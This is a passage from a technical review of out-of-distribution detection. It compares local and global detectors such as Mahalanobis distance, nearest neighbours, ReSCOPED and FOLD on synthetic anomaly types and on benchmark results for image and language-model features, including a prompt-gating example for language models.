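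Even when a model has smoothed the gradient, its predictions can help detect points that fall between clusters. Aithal and colleagues measured how much the model's prediction of the clean data fluctuated near the end of generation. The prediction kept changing for points between clusters when it should have settled. On a two-dimensional grid of 25 clusters, a threshold on this fluctuation removed 96% of the points in the gaps and kept 95% of the valid ones. On generated photographs of hands, it removed 80% of those with missing or extra fingers and kept 81% of the rest. The method needs no class labels, but these tests used samples the model generated, not OOD inputs from other sources.

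### Far along a wide axis

Local detectors can also miss anomalies that a covariance catches easily. Suppose the data are Gaussian with covariance diag(100, 1), and the test point is (60, 0), six standard deviations from the mean along the wide axis. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 36, which only about one ID point in 65 million exceeds.

But T = (3,600/10,000)/1.01 ≈ 0.36 at the test point, which is ordinary, since about 45% of ID points have a lower value. The log-density changes slowly along the wide axis, so the gradient is small even at six standard deviations. The point would have to be nearly 20 standard deviations out for T to exceed its 95th percentile.

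Increasing the noise to a standard deviation of 10 fixes this case by raising the average T at the test point to about 6.9. The same noise would completely blur a ring of radius 1, so the two anomalies need different noise levels. A nearest-neighbour detector catches the point without requiring a choice of noise level. Among 1,000 training points, the most extreme first coordinate is usually a little over 30, so the nearest neighbour would be more than 20 away.

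### Published tests by type of anomaly

Larger synthetic tests also find that the best detector depends on the type of anomaly. Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, compared 30 detectors on tables of data. To control the type of anomaly, they fitted statistical models to real datasets and generated four kinds of artificial anomaly:

- Local anomalies come from the same clusters as normal data, but with five times the covariance.
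- Global anomalies are spread evenly over a range slightly wider than that of the data.
- Dependency anomalies have ordinary values for each feature but lack the usual relationships between features.
- Clustered anomalies form groups of their own, away from the normal data.

Among the 14 detectors that used no labels, the Local Outlier Factor was best on local anomalies, and plain nearest-neighbour distance was best on global and dependency anomalies. The Local Outlier Factor came second on dependency anomalies but did badly on clustered ones, probably because clustered anomalies are one another's neighbours. No detector did well on all four types.

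Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data*, found that the Local Outlier Factor worked best on dependency outliers when it used a very small neighbourhood. The centre of the ring is an extreme example. Each of its coordinates is ordinary on its own, but no point on the ring has both. A covariance can catch dependency outliers when the features are linearly related. For example, if two standardised features have a correlation of 0.95, the point (2, −2) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 160.

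A detector that learns a flexible density can also be weak at detecting local anomalies. *Anomaly Detection with Variance Stabilized Density Estimation* (2023) tested a density-based detector on the same four anomaly types. On a breast-cancer dataset, its AUROC was 0.982 for global anomalies, 0.756 for dependency anomalies and 0.720 for local ones.

*ADBench* also provides evidence of dilution. When up to half of the features were irrelevant, detectors without full labels lost up to 10% of their performance. However, the benchmark doesn't include the class-based Mahalanobis detector used for neural networks, and its training data can contain anomalies. Its rankings therefore don't transfer directly to OOD detection, where the training data normally contain only ID inputs.

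The last table shows how the main detector families perform on the constructed cases. "Too central" means close to the mean of a single cluster in nearly all directions. A confidently misclassified input comes from an unknown class, but the network assigns it to a known class with high confidence. The entries are for anomalies large enough to remain detectable despite dilution, and for Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour tests that flag only large distances.

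| Anomaly | Label-free Mahalanobis | Class-based Mahalanobis | Score-curvature ratio, T | Nearest neighbours | Loss curvature (FOLD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between clusters | Misses | Catches if clusters are classes | Catches | Catches | Catches only near the decision boundary |
| Off a curved surface | Often misses | Often misses | Catches at low noise | Catches if training data are dense | Misses if the prediction is confident |
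| Too central | Misses, but a two-sided test catches it | Misses, but a two-sided test catches it | Catches | Misses in high dimensions | Misses if the prediction is confident |
| Far along a wide axis | Catches | Catches | Misses at low noise | Catches | Misses if the prediction is confident |
| Confidently misclassified | Depends on the feature vector | Catches if the feature vector is far from every class | Catches if the feature vector is atypical | Catches if the feature vector is isolated | Misses |

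## How do local and global detectors compare on the same networks?

Most published comparisons vary the networks, image preparation and test sets along with the detectors, so it is hard to tell what caused a difference in AUROC. Barkley and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem by running one local and one global detector on the same feature vectors. They covered 59 combinations of network and task, 51 with images and 8 with text.

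The global detector is the label-free Mahalanobis distance. The local one, ReSCOPED, applies SCOPED's score-curvature ratio to feature vectors instead of pixels. Tajwar and colleagues had found that detector rankings change from one pair of datasets to another, and Barkley's group wanted to know whether they still do with better features.

### ReSCOPED step by step

1. Run the ID training inputs through a frozen network, meaning one whose weights no longer change, and keep one feature vector per input. For text, average the vectors of all the tokens (words or pieces of words).
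2. Train a small diffusion model on these vectors. It has about 8 million parameters, and training takes two minutes on one graphics processor.
3. For a new input, compute the feature vector z and run the diffusion model once, at a noise level of about 0.1, to get the log-density gradient u(z).
4. Estimate the density curvature with one Jacobian-vector product, and turn the score-curvature ratio T(z) into a detection score as SCOPED does, by looking up how common it is among the ID training inputs.

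ReSCOPED uses one noise level instead of SCOPED's two and drops the sign factor. It also fits the theory better because it learns the density of the ID data, whereas SCOPED's image tests all relied on a diffusion model of celebrity faces.

Barkley and colleagues chose the noise level by trying several on SVHN against CelebA, then kept it for every other task. The choice therefore used OOD data from a pair that also appears in the results. This can't have inflated the comparison much, because both detectors score at least 0.999 on that pair with every network. Average performance over all 59 combinations also stays near its peak across a broad range of noise levels. But a stable average can hide large changes on individual pairs, as it did for SCOPED on images.

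### Where each detector was ahead

The table gives AUROCs for the harder tasks. BERT is a language model from 2018, and Qwen3 is a newer family, here with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. DINOv3 is a family of image transformers trained without labels, in small (S), base (B) and large (L) sizes. SST contains sentences from film reviews, and its OOD data is text from other collections. The ImageNet-200 scores are averages over SSB-hard and NINCO.

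| Network | ID data | Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | CLINC150 | 0.791 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | CLINC150 | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | CLINC150 | 0.867 | 0.861 |
| Qwen3-4B | CLINC150 | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| BERT | SST | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | SST | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | SST | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | SST | 0.951 | 0.949 |
| DINOv3-S | ImageNet-200 | 0.707 | 0.614 |
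| DINOv3-B | ImageNet-200 | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| DINOv3-L | ImageNet-200 | 0.887 | 0.882 |

With BERT, the better detector depends on the task. ReSCOPED is ahead by 0.024 on CLINC150 and behind by 0.163 on SST. With the largest network in each newer family, the two detectors are within 0.005 of each other on every task in the table.

Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as networks improve. Their main evidence from images is that the gap between detectors on ImageNet-200 shrinks from 0.093 to 0.037 to 0.005 as DINOv3 grows. These are absolute differences. The Mahalanobis distance leads with the small network, ReSCOPED with the base one, and the Mahalanobis distance again, barely, with the large one. With three sizes and no repeated runs, it's hard to tell whether the detectors are steadily converging or the difference between them fluctuates and happens to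 be near zero for the large network.

The trend is clearer on SST, where the Mahalanobis distance's lead over ReSCOPED shrinks from 0.175 to 0.058 to 0.002 as Qwen3 gets larger. Nearly all of the change comes from ReSCOPED, the local detector, which rises from 0.764 to 0.949. At every size, both detectors score below the 0.965 that the Mahalanobis distance reached with BERT, a much older network.

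The appendix to the study adds the nine pairs of CIFAR-10, SVHN, CelebA and CIFAR-100 that SCOPED used, each with six image networks. In those 54 comparisons, ReSCOPED is ahead exactly once, by 0.001. Many are ties near 1, but the Mahalanobis distance has some clear leads when CIFAR-10 is the ID data:

| Network | OOD data | Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv1, base | SVHN | 0.761 | 0.683 |
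| DINOv2, base | SVHN | 0.829 | 0.698 |
| ViT-B | CIFAR-100 | 0.869 | 0.759 |
| DINOv3-S | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| DINOv3-B | CIFAR-100 | 0.923 | 0.919 |
| DINOv3-L | CIFAR-100 | 0.970 | 0.969 |

Averaged over the nine pairs, the gap is about 0.02 with DINOv1 and DINOv2 and less than 0.004 with every size of DINOv3. So on these easier tasks, the newer training method nearly closed the gap even in the smallest network, which left little room for a larger one to reduce it further.

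The gap also narrows partly because two AUROCs that both approach 1 must approach each other. With DINOv3-L on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, ReSCOPED scores 0.969, only 0.014 below the other detector's 0.983, yet it puts an ID and an OOD image in the wrong order almost twice as often (3.1% of the time against 1.7%). ImageNet-200 is less affected because neither detector's AUROC is close to 1 there.

Without using labels, ReSCOPED reaches an AUROC of 0.943 on frozen DINOv3-L features, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. This is close to the results from networks fine-tuned on the labelled ID data, which earlier work had argued were necessary for near-OOD detection. Larger networks don't always improve detection. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data, the Mahalanobis AUROC falls slightly as DINOv3 grows, from 0.997 to 0.990 to 0.983.

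### Do equal AUROCs mean equal mistakes?

Two detectors can have the same AUROC on a test and still flag different inputs. Suppose half the OOD inputs are animals and half are textures. If one detector scores 1.0 on animals and 0.8 on textures, and another scores 0.8 on animals and 1.0 on textures, both have an overall AUROC of 0.9.

In the ImageNet results that Park and colleagues report, the relative Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours both average 0.826 over five OOD sets, but their scores differ on individual sets. The relative Mahalanobis distance scores higher on SSB-hard (0.718 versus 0.626), while nearest neighbours scores higher on Textures (0.971 versus 0.861).

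DINOv3-L shows no such trade-off between datasets. The Mahalanobis distance and ReSCOPED have AUROCs of 0.865 and 0.855 on SSB-hard, and 0.908 and 0.910 on NINCO. They could still disagree about individual images within each set. If each detector accepts 30% of the OOD inputs, the share that both accept could be anywhere from 0% to 30%, and AUROC doesn't measure this overlap. Counting the OOD inputs that both accept would measure it directly. Testing a combined detector would largely show whether their mistakes differ, since combining two detectors that make different mistakes usually works better than using either one alone.

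Jaziri and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of agreement by studying other detectors. On a CIFAR-10 network, they compared the Mahalanobis distance, energy and SHE, which compares a feature vector with a stored template for each class. All three placed the various kinds of OOD data in similar relative positions. But this agreement is at the level of whole datasets, and the detection scores for different kinds of OOD data overlapped heavily.

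The comparison also doesn't show whether ReSCOPED's wins come from its local evidence or just its two-sided test. ReSCOPED flags values of T that are unusually low or high, while the Mahalanobis detector flags only large distances. Fitting the same kernel density estimate to the Mahalanobis distances would be a fair control and easy to run.

A two-sided test can also hurt detection. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Barkley and colleagues show that OOD images lie further from the mean in larger DINOv3 models. If nearly all anomalies are unusually far from the mean, also flagging points that are unusually close adds few detections and some false alarms.

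It is also unclear how local ReSCOPED is on these features. If the features followed one Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, T would be proportional to the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the two detectors would measure the same thing. Barkley and colleagues doubt that larger networks simply make the features more Gaussian, because the ID distances spread out as DINOv3 grows. Their inference is reasonable, but this evidence does not test it directly. Artificial anomalies placed between clusters of real feature vectors would be more informative, because scores based on a single covariance and on local density should differ there.

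### A gate in front of a language model

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, a stage called prefill. The feature vectors that a detector needs are therefore available before the first word of the answer. Barkley and colleagues use this to build a gate:

1. Average the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the prompt. For Qwen3-4B this gives 2,560 numbers.
2. Compute the ReSCOPED detection score.
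3. If it exceeds a threshold, refuse to answer or pass the prompt to another system.

The detector adds about 5.4 milliseconds on a single consumer graphics card, an NVIDIA 4090. It doesn't need to run the language model again.

The gate can also score a prompt as it arrives, by averaging over the tokens so far. In the published example, the threshold is the 99th percentile of the ID detection scores. A familiar request's score starts above the threshold and drops below it as more words arrive, while an out-of-scope request's score stays above it for most of the request. Early scores are unreliable because they average only a few tokens and the detector learned from complete requests. The example includes only two requests, so it illustrates the mechanism but can't be used to estimate how often the gate would be right.

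On CLINC150 with Qwen3-4B, the diffusion-based detector has an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.669 for out-of-scope queries, so about two-thirds of its flags are correct on average across all detection rates. The Mahalanobis distance does slightly better, at 0.683, and needs no diffusion model, so it would be the natural first choice for flagging these queries. Either detector suits an assistant with a fixed list of tasks better than a general chatbot, because it is hard to collect prompts that define "familiar" for a general chatbot.

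### Classifiers trained with labels

The networks in the OpenOOD benchmark are ordinary classifiers trained on the labelled ID data, whereas DINOv3 and Qwen3 were trained on huge general datasets. The choice of detector matters a lot for these classifiers. Park and colleagues compared FOLD, their loss-curvature detector, with many others. The table shows average AUROCs over each benchmark's near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

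| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLD | 0.925 | 0.819 | 0.887 | 0.857 | 0.872 |
| AutoFOLD | 0.925 | 0.798 | 0.884 | 0.844 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.922 | 0.817 | 0.885 | 0.826 | 0.862 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.914 | 0.820 | 0.859 | 0.826 | 0.855 |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.898 | 0.786 | 0.874 | 0.816 | 0.844 |
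| Class-based Mahalanobis | 0.879 | 0.658 | 0.696 | 0.667 | 0.725 |

FOLD leads nearest neighbours by about 0.01, but that lead depends on tuning with OOD images, which OpenOOD's rules allow. AutoFOLD does not use OOD images, and its average equals that of nearest neighbours to three decimal places.

Nearest neighbours outperform the class-based Mahalanobis distance by 0.137. The relative Mahalanobis distance recovers 0.130 of that gap, although it too uses only means and covariances, with no information about where individual training examples lie. Most of the plain version's deficit therefore comes from how it uses the global summary, and a global detector can avoid it.

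Subtracting the label-free distance removes directions in which the class means don't differ, which apparently add more noise than signal on these networks. Nearest neighbours avoid the problem partly by dividing each feature vector by its length, which the plain Mahalanobis detector in this table doesn't do. Müller and Hein found that this normalisation alone improves the Mahalanobis distance on most networks, so it probably accounts for some of the apparent advantage of local evidence.

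The individual ImageNet results fit this explanation:

| OOD data | Class-based Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | FOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 0.485 | 0.718 | 0.626 | 0.740 |
| NINCO | 0.624 | 0.822 | 0.796 | 0.828 |
| iNaturalist | 0.637 | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.920 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.870 | 0.900 |
| Textures | 0.898 | 0.861 | 0.971 | 0.899 |

Subtraction worsens detection only on Textures. The close-up patterns in that set probably differ from photographs of objects in ways that ImageNet's classes don't differ from one another, and the relative distance discards those differences. Nearest neighbours keep them and do best on Textures. On SSB-hard, whose classes resemble ImageNet's, the relative distance does better than nearest neighbours.

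Which detector scores higher also depends on the architecture. Over four other ImageNet networks, the relative distance averages 0.848 and nearest neighbours average 0.838. On one of these networks, a DenseNet, the relative distance scores 0.793 and nearest neighbours score 0.729.

### What pretraining changes

The two sets of results differ in training as well as in detectors. Seleznova and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly by comparing two networks with similar accuracy for each ID dataset, one pretrained on a large general image collection and then fine-tuned, and the other trained only on the ID data. The table gives average AUROCs, using the class-based Mahalanobis distance.

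| ID data | Pretrained? | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Largest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 0.907 | 0.922 | 0.821 | 0.855 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 0.837 | 0.839 | 0.821 | 0.843 |
| ImageNet | Yes | 0.747 | 0.730 | 0.617 | 0.676 |
| ImageNet | No | 0.436 | 0.613 | 0.715 | 0.839 |

Both distance-based detectors do better with pretrained features on both datasets. Detectors based on the network's output do much worse with them on ImageNet and about the same on CIFAR-100. Seleznova and colleagues suggest that general-purpose features suppress the odd behaviour that output-based detectors rely on. (One sentence in their paper recommends distance-based methods for networks without pretraining, but their results point the other way.)

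The ImageNet results for local and global detectors follow the same pattern as the DINOv3 and Qwen3 results. Nearest neighbours lead the Mahalanobis distance by 0.177 without pretraining but trail it by 0.018 with pretraining. On CIFAR-100, pretraining does not narrow the gap, which is 0.002 without it and 0.015 with it.

The Mahalanobis distance's mean AUROC of 0.436 is below chance. It scores 0.919 on Textures but only 0.306 on Places, 0.285 on SUN and 0.233 on iNaturalist. On those three sets, the OOD images usually lie closer to the class means than the ID images do. The distance therefore helps distinguish the two groups, but a detector that flags only large distances usually ranks them in the wrong order. Short feature vectors could produce this pattern, and normalisation or a two-sided test might recover much of the loss. Nearest neighbours score near chance on the same three sets,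 so their large lead comes mainly from avoiding this reversal.

The networks in both the ImageNet and CIFAR-100 pairs differ in architecture as well as pretraining. On ImageNet, the pretrained network has 101 layers and the other has 50. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture, although the distance-based detectors improve in both pairs.

### The case against using classifiers at all

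Li and colleagues argue that these comparisons miss a more basic problem, which is that neither kind of detector measures whether an input came from a different distribution. A feature-based detector measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and an output-based detector measures whether the network is unsure which label to give. A better formula for the detection score cannot fix this.

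They trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD feature vectors, and counted any shortfall from a perfect AUROC on new examples as error from indistinguishable features. As mentioned earlier, the Mahalanobis distance improves when it keeps only the most useful directions, and they attributed this gain to removing irrelevant features. For vision transformers, these two sources account for nearly all of the detector's error.

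Larger networks reduce the error only slowly. Li and colleagues tested networks up to ViT-G/14, a very large DINOv2 model, on ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes. Even with ViT-G/14, the linear classifier's AUROC was below 0.95, and the best ordinary detector scored well below the linear classifier. On this account, two detectors could agree on a large network because both miss the same indistinguishable inputs.

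The linear classifier's shortfall applies only to detectors that draw a flat boundary, so calling it irreducible is too strong. A linear classifier can't separate the centre of a ring from the ring, however many labelled examples it gets, but a nearest-neighbour detector can do so easily. Local detectors could therefore do better, though they may not on real features.

Output-based detectors have difficulty with the many ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes, because the network is rightly unsure about them even though they are ID. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, output-based detectors had an AUROC of about 0.6. FOLD's curvature largely measures the same uncertainty, so it should have the same problem. It is also sensitive to how different the competing classes are, which would make the problem worse for a photograph of, say,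 a dog in a truck.

They make a similar objection to detectors that rely on uncertainty about the weights, such as those based on the Laplace approximation. As ID data accumulate, that uncertainty shrinks towards zero, even though OOD inputs still exist. In their experiment with a last-layer Laplace approximation, detection got worse as the training set grew. The argument depends on the data eventually determining every weight. In the earlier two-weight example, no number of training examples with x₂ = 0 would reduce the uncertainty about w₂, so the unfamiliar input would stay detectable.

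### Better densities and worse detectors

The objection also applies to density models. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD are proportional to p(x | OOD)/p(x), and a model of the ID data estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with normally distributed ID and OOD data, with means 0 and 2 and variance 1. A perfect ID density flags values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong density centred far below 0 flags large values of x and reaches 0.921, the best possible for these two distributions.

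The wrong density scores higher than the perfect one because it happens to encode the direction of the anomalies. If the OOD mean were −2, the wrong density would score 0.079, while the perfect density would still score 0.855. The example therefore shows what a detector loses without information about the OOD distribution, but not that a poor density is a sensible choice when that distribution is unknown.

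Their experiment on real features is stronger evidence. They fitted one Gaussian per class to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, then gradually replaced the covariances with the identity matrix. At every step, the fit to the ID data got worse and OOD detection improved. Dividing by the variance gives less weight to the directions in which the training data vary most, and on some networks those directions separate unfamiliar classes from familiar ones.

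Li and colleagues also consider typicality a somewhat arbitrary criterion, since different definitions can lead to very different detectors. For example, the score-curvature ratio can disagree with the entropy-based definition even for a Gaussian.

### Pretrained features and faulty benchmarks

The label-free results on frozen networks provide a partial answer. A network pretrained on more than a billion varied images is much more likely than a three-class classifier to have features that separate dogs from cats, and the AUROC of 0.970 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 suggests that DINOv3-L has them. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining usually helps. But it changes the problem, because the "unfamiliar" classes may well have been in the pretraining data. The detector then tests whether an input belongs to the chosen ID set, and the result may be little evidence of how it handles inputs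 that are new to the network.

Some apparent failures come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) traced an AUROC of 0.326 to a class of office memos that a benchmark split had labelled OOD. Memos were in both the network's training data and the detector's ID data, so the detector had correctly scored them as familiar. Removing the class and retraining the network raised the same detector's AUROC to 0.911, that of Mahalanobis distance from 0.555 to 0.937, and that of nearest neighbours from 0.634 to 0.924. The fault had therefore affected both local and global detectors.

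Balachandran presents this as a complement to Li and colleagues' argument, which the rest of the study mostly supports. A test for the same fault flagged only one of 24 standard dataset pairs, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and Balachandran attributes that result to the pair being hard. In 19 settings without the fault, a linear classifier trained with labelled OOD examples scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to ID data matched it.
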